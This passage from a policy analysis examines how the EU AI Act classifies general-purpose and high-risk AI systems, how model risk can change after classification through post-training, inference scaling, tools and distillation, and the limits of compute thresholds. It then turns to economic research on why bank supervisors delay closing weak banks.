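CERRE's central point is that the test for substantial modification compares a system with an assessed baseline. The retailer's system has one because its conformity assessment records its purpose and the changes its provider planned. A general-purpose assistant outside the high-risk tier has never had such an assessment. Its purpose is to help with office work, which includes comparing candidates, so it is hard to tell when staff have gone beyond that purpose.

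Regulators could avoid the comparison by treating any contribution to a listed use as a change of purpose. CERRE objects that such a low bar could turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate regulation. The employer with the office assistant has few duties under the Act beyond helping its staff understand AI. As a provider, it would need a risk-management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it did not write. It could also face fines as high as those for model providers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

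The Act also gives an intermediate role to the deployer of a high-risk system, who must follow the provider's instructions and arrange human oversight. These duties would suit the employer much better than a provider's. But the employer can have that role only if another company is the provider, which is a practical argument for the Commission's focus on the assistant's maker.

A high bar for classifying general-purpose systems as high-risk also has a drawback. An applicant suffers the same harm whether a general-purpose assistant or a dedicated recruiting tool unfairly ranks them last. And if high-risk duties apply only to the dedicated tool, employers have a reason to use the assistant instead.

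CERRE leans towards a high threshold for treating routine updates as substantial modifications, but suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to one. These checks would help with the retailer's system but not with the office assistant, which still has no baseline. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, although the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Microsoft sells workplace assistants and would benefit from a high threshold. The lack of a baseline follows from the Act's wording, regardless of who funded the research.

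Early evidence suggests that doubtful cases are common. According to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025), the appliedAI study described in the first section covered more than 100 systems. The researchers could not classify 40 per cent of them, so the high-risk share under the drafts of the Act they used could have been between 18 and 58 per cent. Al-Maamari adds that vague classifications may discourage investment, but the study's count does not test that claim.

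### What the Commission's guidelines have settled

The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final guidelines will not bind the courts.

If the final version keeps the draft's approach, a hiring tool will not be exempt from the high-risk tier just because a recruiter makes the final decision, and a maker will not be able to market an assistant for every purpose while excluding hiring only in its terms of service. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) adds that the Article 6(3) exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

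The draft restates Article 25 but leaves the details to separate guidelines that the Commission is still preparing, so the employer whose staff ignore a clear exclusion has no answer yet. The Commission also plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to its list in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. CERRE wants these to include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does. It also asks for guidance on agents and on chains of systems like the hospital's.

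Some deployers will have to check for changes themselves once the postponed high-risk duties begin in December 2027. They must assess a listed system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and update the assessment if relevant elements change (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so an employer that regards its assistant as an ordinary office tool would have no reason to do the first assessment.

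## How does a model's risk change after it is classified?

A general-purpose model's risk can change in at least six ways after it is classified, and most of them leave its training compute unchanged.

| Route | What happens | Does training compute record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Developers adjust the model's parameters again | Yes, but the total may rise much less than the abilities do |
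| More computation at the time of use | The model works longer on each request | No |
| Tools and autonomy | Added software lets the model search, run programs or act in many steps | No |
| Distillation | A developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one | Only in the smaller model's own total, which can be low |
| Growth in users | More people and companies rely on the model | No |
| Newly discovered abilities | People find out what the model could already do | No |

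### Further training

Pre-training usually takes most of the computation. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems or do specialised work, and they can repeat this phase for as long as the model is on sale. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, report that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, and the highest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 per cent.

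If the maker of Tern, the hypothetical model at 9 × 10^24 operations, spent another 1 per cent on post-training, the recorded total would rise to about 9.1 × 10^24, still below the 10^25 threshold. With a fivefold gain, the bottom of Heim and Koessler's range, Tern would perform like a model trained with 4.5 × 10^25. This is an extreme case, because a model on sale has already had much of this training and a later round will usually add less.

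Post-training has since become a larger share of the cost of training a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts its share at about 20 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from grades, for one model and $0.9 million for another. For the more expensive model, 44 per cent of the cost went on the attempts, 44 per cent on updating the model and 13 per cent on grading. As spending on post-training grows, training compute reflects more of the change that post-training makes to a model, but regulators have to decide which parts of the process to count.

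Some changes add very little to a model's training compute under any counting rule. *Thomson* (2026) describes further training of existing models, including one project to change a small model's values that took 1.2 × 10^20 operations, or about 49 hours on a single AI chip. That is roughly one eighty-thousandth of the threshold. Training on this scale can change which requests a model complies with, which affects its risk even if its abilities stay the same.

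*Thomson* also puts its largest model at 4.6 × 10^23 operations and concludes that the systemic-risk tier does not apply. The figure appears to cover only the added training, not the computation used to train the original model.

### More computation at the time of use

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, so its operator can often get better answers by using more computation on each request, which researchers call inference scaling. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that ten times as much computation per request often helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training.

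By Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in the compute a model uses to answer a request is equivalent to multiplying its pre-training compute by 10^0.7, or about five. If Tern's maker let it work ten times as long on each request, its effective training compute would rise from 9 × 10^24 to about 4.5 × 10^25, but the recorded total would not change.

The estimate is based on studies from 2021 and 2023, before the first reasoning models. The gains are largest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers, and in work that takes people a long time. Many techniques stop benefiting from more computation beyond a certain point, though developers were raising that limit quickly when Ord wrote. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

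Newer figures suggest that reasoning has sped up progress considerably. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks the best models with an index that combines many standard tests (benchmarks). The top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Developers also give reasoning models extra training, so the difference cannot be attributed to computation at the time of use alone.

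Ord wrote after reports that larger pre-training runs had disappointed the leading companies, as did Caputo (2025) in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Caputo warned that rules based on the size of those runs could lose their effect just as new sources of risk appeared. Epoch AI still estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. This six-year average could hide a recent slowdown, but it gives little support to the idea that companies have stopped scaling up training. They seem to have started scaling up inference as well.

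Computation at the time of use also depends on the customer. Two companies can get different levels of ability from the same model because one pays for more computation, but the model's tier is the same for both. Ord considers adding this computation to the threshold but sees a serious difficulty, which is that the rule would then have to identify dangerous uses of models rather than dangerous models.

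### Tools, smaller models and more users

Once a company connects a model to tools such as email or a programming environment, the model can work through a long task and correct its own mistakes. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that such an agent's abilities come as much from the surrounding software as from the model. Caputo considers it a weakness that the Act's rules for general-purpose AI apply to models, since systems and agents may be replacing models as significant sources of risk.

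Some developers try to allow for this in their safety tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that tests its models with the tools an attacker could add. It gives the company's framework only 25 per cent for its treatment of later improvements and says it needs more detail. Such tests can cover only tools that exist or that the testers can foresee, so their results become less reliable as new tools appear.

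In distillation, a developer has a large model produce many answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The large model doesn't change, but some of its abilities now exist in a second model that costs less to run. Ansari points out that compressed models can run on consumer hardware, where controls that depend on a cloud provider can't reach them. The computation used to generate the training data counts towards the small model's total, but that total may still be far lower than the large model's.

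More users can increase the expected harm even if the model and its software stay the same. If Tern gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of a million, 100,000 conversations a day produce about one case every ten days, and 100 million produce about 100 cases a day. Heim and Koessler add that people rely more heavily on capable models, so a failure can do more harm. The Act can account for this growth only through designation.

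Providers in the systemic-risk tier can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties. Those that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code commit to running lighter tests at set trigger points throughout the model's life. They can define these points by the computation available at the time of use, by user access or by what the model can act on. The chapter applies only to models already in the systemic-risk tier. Tern's maker has made no such commitment, although changes of this kind could mean that Tern no longer belongs in the ordinary tier.

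### Hidden abilities and Claude Mythos Preview

People sometimes discover that a model could do something dangerous all along. In that case its tier was too low from the start, even if neither the provider nor an authority had the evidence to know it. The discovery can also increase the risk, because attackers learn what to try.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to distinguish a new ability from an old one that nobody had used much. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence and separated the skill of finding flaws in software from that of writing exploits, which take advantage of those flaws.

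Mythos was clearly better at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into one index. The April version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

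Anthropic had an earlier internal version of Mythos, under the same name, with cyber abilities very close to those of GPT-5.5. Some people who saw no great advance in Mythos had looked at results for that version. Others had compared Mythos with GPT-5.5 on benchmarks where both scored near the maximum, which hid the difference. An authority that classified Mythos from accurate tests of the early version would still have underestimated the model that Anthropic gave to its partners.

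The evidence is weaker on finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. AISLE, a start-up, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Part of the apparent jump may therefore have been an ability that older models already had but that companies had not yet paid to use on a large scale.

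Training compute may have reflected some of the real improvement. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fits the earlier trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US policy institute IAPS, notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already made a notable jump in February 2026.

The jump probably would not have changed the tier. In a speculative estimate, Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, at about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, or 15 times the threshold for the systemic-risk tier. Mythos would presumably be in that tier too. The Act requires providers in that tier to keep reassessing their models, but it has no higher tier for a model that moves far ahead of the rest.

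### ESM3, a protein model below the threshold

A specialised model can be dangerous with much less training. ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in what is missing. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3 should be in the systemic-risk tier, although its training took only about 10^24 operations.

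They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. ESM3's smallest version is free to download for academic research, while the two larger ones run on an online service that applies safety filters to requests.

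The evidence for this is thin. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, and ran no experiments. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. They respond that small improvements at several steps can add up. For example, if an attacker's chance of passing each of four independent steps rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance of passing all four would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 16 in 10,000. Obtaining materials and working in a laboratory would still be major obstacles.

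ESM3's risk also depends on other models. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot without working safeguards could give a novice much of the knowledge needed to use ESM3. Better chatbots could therefore make ESM3 more dangerous even if ESM3 itself does not change, and its maker cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

ESM3 faces a legal obstacle before the 10^25 threshold matters, because only a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk tier. The Act does not specify whether a model that performs many tasks within biology is general enough. Its preamble supports including models with at least a billion parameters and broad training, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. But ESM3 does not generate the language, images or video that the Commission's indicator requires, and the guidelines list models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the category.

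Qureshi and colleagues note that the Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences, which suggests that legislators had models like ESM3 in mind. They propose that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3. The Commission could also revise the guidelines, or legislators could allow designation of models that are not general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest remedy in the short term.

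Qureshi and colleagues attribute about 10^24 training operations to the smallest version, but this figure is too high. Under the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens give only about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If the lower estimate is right, the problem is worse, because the version that people can download is also below the 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models, and no plausible change to the systemic-risk threshold would cover it.

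### Old models above the threshold

More and more models stay in the systemic-risk tier after better ones have overtaken them. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a model trained with the most compute today will have used less than a hundredth of what frontier models use in three years.

Epoch AI's latest count has 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold, including GPT-4 from 2023, and another 22 that might be above it. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the current number is almost certainly higher. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. At the time, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

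In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028 (90 per cent confidence interval), with a median of 165. They projected the world's supply of AI computation, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided it among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

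Their total may be higher or lower than the number of models the Act will cover. Some of the models will never be sold in the EU, and some image and video models may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast leaves out models that other companies have modified, and the underlying database includes only notable models.

A higher fixed threshold would have the same problem later. Kumar and Manning expect 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The number of models covered is much steadier if the threshold moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run.

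The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. Their assumption was still plausible in mid-2025, because the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers. It will be wrong if many more companies begin to train models at this scale, as Kumar and Manning expect.

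Erben and colleagues advise regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the current threshold should rise because it covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. A regulator has a limited number of people who can evaluate models, so evaluating GPT-4 leaves them less time for its successors.

An old model is not necessarily over-classified. If GPT-4 could help someone carry out an attack in 2023, the release of better models did not remove that ability. Its risk falls if defences improve, or if the better models help protect against such an attack. Erben and colleagues therefore ask regulators to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to identify frontier models should rise as training runs grow, but one meant to capture a fixed level of ability should fall, because developers keep finding ways to reach that level with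 less computation.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which favours the first aim. An old model can therefore fall outside the definition without becoming less dangerous.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk but defend it as an initial filter. They argue that a threshold should identify models that deserve a closer look, and that test results should then determine which safeguards those models need. A provider can estimate training compute before training begins and knows it before release, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it is trained or count its users until people start using it. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a compute threshold keeps most small companies out of the stricter tier.

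Outsiders can in principle check a model's reported compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a compute estimate based on the hardware with one based on parameters and data, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that, in practice, threshold rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the Act lets authorities demand data from cloud companies. Estimates from public information are also rough. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of models whose true figure it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a model at 10^23 from one at 10^25, but not to tell which side of the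 threshold Tern is on.

Training compute predicts some measures of a model's ability better than others. Erben and colleagues cite a study of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute predicted text better. But compute was only weakly related to average scores across many tasks and did not reliably predict performance on a single task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best results developers achieved after post-training rose steadily with pre-training compute, although the gain from post-training depended on the task. This supports using compute to estimate what developers might get out of a model, but regulators often worry about a particular ability, such as writing exploits, which compute may not predict.

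Two of Heim and Koessler's arguments have become weaker since 2024. They wanted to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning used so little, but the figures for DeepSeek-R1 make that harder to defend. The Act counts both pre-training and fine-tuning. They also argued that a provider could not easily avoid the threshold, because a model trained with less compute would generally be less capable, but inference scaling lets a developer recover some of that capability later. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, but still considers thresholds useful for picking out models to examine.

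The case for classifying models by training compute is strongest before release, when regulators have little other information. Heim and Koessler rejected capability tests and user numbers as first filters because they come too late or are hard to measure early. Once a model is on the market, authorities can test the version people are using and ask how many users it has, which gives them newer and more informative measures than training compute.

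## Why do bank supervisors delay action against weak banks?

Bank supervisors have often delayed action even when they had good measures of a bank's weakness. In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç followed the largest banks in 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. The private banks that governments eventually took over or closed had been losing an average of 1.9 per cent of their assets a year, while the survivors earned 1.7 per cent. Unless nearly all the losses came in the final year, the failed banks had lost money for several years before the government intervened.

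Some economists blame such delays on supervisors' own interests, and others argue that waiting can be the right decision. Either way, the cost of waiting depends on what the bank's owners do in the meantime.

### Why an insolvent bank gambles

Suppose a bank has assets worth 95 and owes its depositors 100. If the supervisor closes it today, the owners get nothing and the government's deposit insurer pays the missing 5. If the bank stays open, its owners can make a bet that gains 20 or loses 30 with equal odds, an average loss of 5.

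| | Assets | Owners' share | Insurer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank closed today | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Bet succeeds | 115 | 15 | 0 |
| Bet fails | 65 | 0 | 35 |
| Average outcome of the bet | 90 | 7.5 | 17.5 |

The owners still want to make the bet because they have nothing left to lose and gain 7.5 on average. The insurer's expected cost rises by 12.5, which is the sum of the owners' gain and the 5 that the bet loses on average. Uninsured depositors might withdraw their money if they learned of the bet, but insured depositors have little reason to care.

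The owners of a healthy bank would not want to make the same bet. If the bank has assets of 130 and debts of 100, its owners have 30 today and would have either 50 or nothing afterwards, an average of 25. They would bear the whole expected loss and also risk the profits they expect from staying in business. Bhattacharya, Boot and Thakor (1995), in *The Economics of Bank Regulation*, describe a model in which a bank takes as little risk as possible if those future profits are large enough, and otherwise as much as possible.

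Economists call the insolvent bank's behaviour "gambling for resurrection". The bank in the example recovers half the time, and when it does, the supervisor who waited looks wise, even though waiting more than tripled the insurer's expected cost. Kane and Yu (1994) argue in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost* that delay in the 1980s had this effect on US savings and loan associations (thrifts), which took deposits and lent mainly for housing. The longer the insolvent thrifts stayed open, the more projects they accumulated that were worth less than they cost.

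### Careers and politics

The economist Edward Kane attributes much of the delay to a principal-agent problem. Supervisors act on behalf of taxpayers, who ultimately back the deposit insurer, but they also have interests of their own. In *Principal-Agent Problems in S&L Salvage*, Kane (1990) argues that such problems were mainly responsible for the collapse of the thrifts' insurer and also slowed the work of the agency that Congress then created to deal with insolvent thrifts.

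In the example, closing the bank costs taxpayers 5, while waiting costs them 17.5 on average. But the official in charge has different incentives. Closing the bank guarantees a loss now, angers its owners and borrowers, and may reduce the official's job offers from banks later. If the official waits, there is an even chance that the loss never appears, and if it does, a successor may have to explain it.

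An insurer may also be short of money. Kane (1987), in *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform*, warned that losses the industry had not yet recognised were weakening insurers' capacity to discipline or take over failing institutions. An insurer with only 3 in its fund cannot pay the 5 needed to close the bank in the example. It would have to ask legislators for money and admit that its fund was inadequate.

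Giving supervisors more powers would not remove these incentives. Carnell (2010) argues in *Regulators' Incentives* that US regulators already had ample powers to keep banks safe but did not use them adequately, because they had reasons to be lax in good times. Strict supervision has no political constituency until it is too late, because bankers and borrowers notice its burdens immediately and taxpayers notice its absence only after a collapse.

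Brown and Dinç provide evidence that politics affects when governments intervene in weak banks. Governments were less likely to take over or close a bank in the second half of the electoral cycle, even after controlling for the bank's capital and income. Sound supervision would have no obvious reason to follow the electoral calendar. This evidence concerns governments, however, and Kane's claim about the careers of individual officials is harder to test.

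If career concerns contribute to delay, changing how examiners are paid could help. A proposal published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, would link examiners' pay to the prices of banks' securities, mainly their debt. Debt holders lose money if a bank fails but gain little if its gambles succeed, so examiners paid this way would share the cost of leaving a weak bank open.

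### The supervisor's reputation

Closing a bank can also embarrass its supervisor, because it suggests that earlier inspections failed. Boot and Thakor modelled this in 1993, and Bhattacharya and colleagues summarise their work. In their model, a supervisor oversees a bank for two periods. In the first, the supervisor can check the bank's investments and order a change if they are too risky. Before the second, the supervisor decides how far the bank's capital may fall before it is closed.

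Under the best rule for society, the supervisor would close the bank once its capital was so low that it would choose a gamble like the one above. But the supervisor also wants a reputation for good monitoring, and so lets capital fall further before closing the bank. The bank expects this leniency and takes more risk in the first period, while it is still healthy.

Eto (2002), in *The Ministry of Finance and the Disclosure of Bad Debts in Japan*, offers a similar explanation for Japan in the 1990s. In Eto's model, concern for its reputation made the ministry reluctant to disclose the banks' bad loans. That reluctance delayed the ministry's rescue operations and made the crisis worse. An AI authority that had placed an AI model in too low a tier could have a similar reason not to reconsider the tier.

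A supervisor can have unselfish reasons to protect its reputation. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, assume a supervisor who cares only about society's total output. Depositors cannot tell a sound bank from an unsound one, so they rely on the supervisor to screen banks before licensing them. Nobody knows how good the supervisor is at screening, so when one bank fails, depositors lose confidence in every other bank the supervisor licensed, even if the banks have not lent to each other and hold unrelated assets.

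For example, suppose a good supervisor licenses sound banks 90 per cent of the time and a bad one only 50 per cent of the time. Depositors think there is a 60 per cent chance that theirs is good, so they expect a licensed bank to be sound with a probability of 74 per cent. Then they learn that one bank was unsound. Under Bayes' rule, the chance that the supervisor is good falls to 23 per cent, and the chance that the next bank is sound falls to 59 per cent. (This assumes that good and bad supervisors are equally likely to discover an unsound bank later.)

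If depositors need at least 65 per cent to keep their money in banks, they will now withdraw it. Yet the banking system may still be worth keeping at 59 per cent, because depositors receive only part of the value that banks create. A supervisor who secretly leaves the unsound bank open wastes some money on it but may save the others.

Morrison and White find that quietly delaying action against a weak bank can be the best policy only when the supervisor's reputation is middling. If the supervisor has a strong reputation, other banks will survive news of the action. If its reputation is very weak, it screens banks so badly that the banking system is not worth saving. People are also less willing to deposit money if they expect supervisors to hide failures. Morrison and White therefore recommend forcing supervisors with weak reputations to be transparent.

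They illustrate this with three British banks in the financial crisis of 2007–08. Depositors ran on Northern Rock after the Bank of England announced emergency funding for it, but not on HBOS or RBS, which received secret loans. This fits the theory, but the banks differed in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

### Threats that supervisors do not carry out

Even a supervisor with no career or reputation to protect may find it hard to close a bank. Supervisors want banks to believe that reckless lending will lead to closure. Once the loans have gone bad, the threat has failed to prevent them, and closing the bank does further harm. In a 1994 model by Mailath and Mester, which Bhattacharya and colleagues also describe, that harm is the loss of the bank's services for a period. Its borrowers, for instance, may have no other lender that knows them.

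Suppose closing the bank in the example would cost its customers 8. A supervisor who counts everyone's gains and losses leaves it open, because the bet destroys only 5 on average, while one who counts only the insurer's money closes it, because closure costs the insurer 5 and waiting costs it 17.5. Mailath and Mester likewise find that the decision depends on whose losses the supervisor counts. The resulting policy is not simply to close every insolvent bank and spare every solvent one.

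Leaving a weak bank open may be reasonable in a single case, but other bankers see that the supervisor spared it and have less reason to avoid the same risks. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because the supervisor would like to promise strictness in advance but prefers leniency once a bank is weak.

A supervisor who expects to deal with the same banks for years has some reason to keep the promise, since breaking it would make later threats less credible. A law can also help. Kasa and Spiegel, in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, think the US law of 1991 commits supervisors to some extent, even if it contains generous exceptions.

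### Too many weak banks at once

Closure becomes more costly when many banks fail together. If one of ten banks fails, the other nine can compete to buy it, and its loans pass to people who know how to manage them. If seven fail, the three survivors do not have enough cash to buy them all. Acharya and Yorulmazer explain in *Cash-in-the-Market Pricing and Optimal Bank Bailout Policy* that prices then fall and the assets may go to buyers who have money but manage them badly. The government may do better to rescue some of the failed banks.

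Acharya and Yorulmazer show in *Too many to fail* that rescuing banks when many fail at once encourages banks to make similar investments. Bankers can foresee that their bank may be rescued if it fails with others but not if it fails alone. Similar investments make a joint failure more likely. Small banks have a stronger incentive to invest this way than large banks, which may expect a rescue even if they fail alone.

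Governments may be slower to act when many banks are weak, but in theory they also have a reason to act quickly, because a failing bank left open might bring down the rest. Brown and Dinç tested whether they are slower, using the ten largest banks in each of 21 countries, including Indonesia, Mexico, Russia and Turkey. They followed each bank from January 1994 until it failed, another bank acquired it, or 2000 ended. The analysis covers only private banks, because no bank that stayed in government ownership throughout lost its licence. Of the 164 private banks, governments took over 34 and closed 6, and other banks acquired 32.

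Brown and Dinç estimated each bank's hazard rate, the rate at which banks fail at a given moment among those that have survived until then. Acquisitions complicate the estimate because, when a rival buys a weak bank, nobody can observe whether the government would have closed it. Brown and Dinç therefore estimated the hazards of failure and acquisition together and allowed the two to be related.

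They then asked whether a bank's risk of government takeover or closure depended on the health of the other large banks in its country, measured by their average capital ratio. If governments considered only the bank itself, the other banks' health should make no difference once the estimate accounted for the bank's own capital, income and size.

As the health of a country's other banks rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the hazard of a government takeover or closure increased by about 15 to 40 per cent. Governments took over or closed roughly 5 per cent of private banks a year across the whole sample. If that were the rate in a country with weak banks, an equally weak bank in a country with healthy ones would face a rate of about 6 to 7 per cent. The effect was larger for big banks and for banks with little capital or income.

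Ordinary economic trouble cannot easily explain this result. A recession weakens all banks, so it should make closures more common when other banks are weak, but Brown and Dinç found the opposite. The effect also remained when they controlled for growth, inflation, exchange rates, banking crises and International Monetary Fund loans, and when their measure of other banks' health excluded banks that later failed.

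Brown and Dinç also examined why governments delay. The effect was weaker in countries with a budget surplus or a small deficit, which suggests that governments delay partly because they cannot easily afford to clean up the banks. Brown and Dinç found no sign that fear of contagion was responsible. A bank's borrowing from other banks had no significant effect, nor did having a public credit rating, which should make its closure less of a surprise. However, the test of bank borrowing was weak because these loans are often overnight and the data were annual.

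The study counts only takeovers and closures, so a government that lent to a weak bank or bought its bad loans would appear to have done nothing. No reliable data exist on such measures.

Kasa and Spiegel found similar evidence in the US. They studied 12,303 commercial banks from 1992 to 1997, of which 113 failed. Among banks with very little capital, regulators closed 7.8 per cent in states whose banks were in the worst condition and 16.1 per cent in states whose banks were only slightly below average. The pattern was less regular in states above the average, but the full statistical analysis also showed that regulators were more likely to close a weak bank if its neighbours were strong.

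Kasa and Spiegel offer an explanation more favourable to supervisors. A supervisor sees a bank's results but cannot tell bad management from bad luck. Comparing the bank with others helps, because bad luck such as a property crash hurts them all. Suppose the rule is to close any bank whose capital ratio is more than three percentage points below the average. In a normal year, when the average is 8 per cent, a bank at 4 per cent must close. If a crash lowers the average to 5 per cent, a bank at 4 per cent stays open because it has done almost as well as the rest.

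In their model, this relative rule makes banks take as much care as a fixed minimum would, at a lower expected cost to taxpayers. It is stricter than the fixed rule in good times and more lenient in bad times. The saving grows as shocks that affect all banks, such as changes in interest rates, become more variable.

Leniency when many banks are weak could therefore reflect a government avoiding a large bill, a supervisor making allowance for bad luck, or both. The link with budget deficits favours the first explanation in the emerging economies, since a rule designed only to separate bad luck from bad management would not depend on the government's finances. Kasa and Spiegel's rule also has a weakness during a crash, because the supervisor has to leave unlucky banks open after they have lost their capital, when they have the strongest reason to gamble.

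### The case for waiting

Kane and Yu report that supervisors who forbear usually say they are nursing weak banks back to health. This argument can have merit. Bhattacharya and colleagues compare two models of bank closure. In the first, the only aim is to keep the government's costs down, and forbearance is never the best choice. The second adds bankruptcy costs and the chance that owners will put in new money, and forbearance is sometimes the better policy.

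A reputation for quick action can also frighten depositors. Schilling's *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* analyses a supervisor who steps in after depositors have withdrawn a certain amount. If the supervisor tolerates fewer withdrawals, depositors may try to get their money out before the intervention, and runs become more common.

*Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (Kocherlakota and Shim, 2005) makes the most detailed case that leaving an insolvent bank open can be right. In its example, an entrepreneur borrows to open a restaurant and offers a house as collateral, which the bank can seize if the loan is not repaid. Then land prices collapse. The restaurant is doing as well as before, but the threat of seizing the house is no longer enough to make the entrepreneur repay.

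Their model has three groups: entrepreneurs who borrow, depositors whose money funds the loans, and taxpayers who can insure the depositors. It rests on four main assumptions:

- Each project grows in value the longer it runs, so stopping it early wastes some of its return.
- An entrepreneur can walk away with the project and lose only the collateral. The bank can therefore never collect more than the collateral is worth to the borrower.
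- Depositors can withdraw their money at any time.
- The value of collateral rises and falls for all borrowers together, for reasons unrelated to their projects.

Without deposit insurance, depositors would want to stop projects that are still good when collateral loses its value, so that they could recover what they could. Deposit insurance prevents this waste. Taxpayers pay the depositors after a collapse and, in return, collect premiums when collateral holds its value. They will agree only if they do not expect to lose money overall, so the best policy depends on how likely a collapse seemed when they made the agreement.

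Suppose depositors put 100 into projects that will return 150. If the collateral holds its value, entrepreneurs repay in full to keep it, which leaves up to 50 for premiums after depositors get their 100. If the collateral becomes worthless, entrepreneurs repay nothing and taxpayers owe depositors 100.

With a 10 per cent chance of collapse, taxpayers can expect to collect up to 45 in premiums and pay out 10, so they can afford to insure depositors fully and let every project finish. In that case, the supervisor should forbear after a collapse, even though taxpayers are then certain to pay.

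If the chance of collapse is 50 per cent, taxpayers can expect to receive at most 25 in premiums and to pay out 50, so they would refuse the agreement. They would break even at a one-in-three chance. At 50 per cent, the agreement works only if the supervisor stops some projects after a collapse and uses the proceeds to repay depositors. If stopping a project returns the money invested in it, the supervisor must stop at least half of them.

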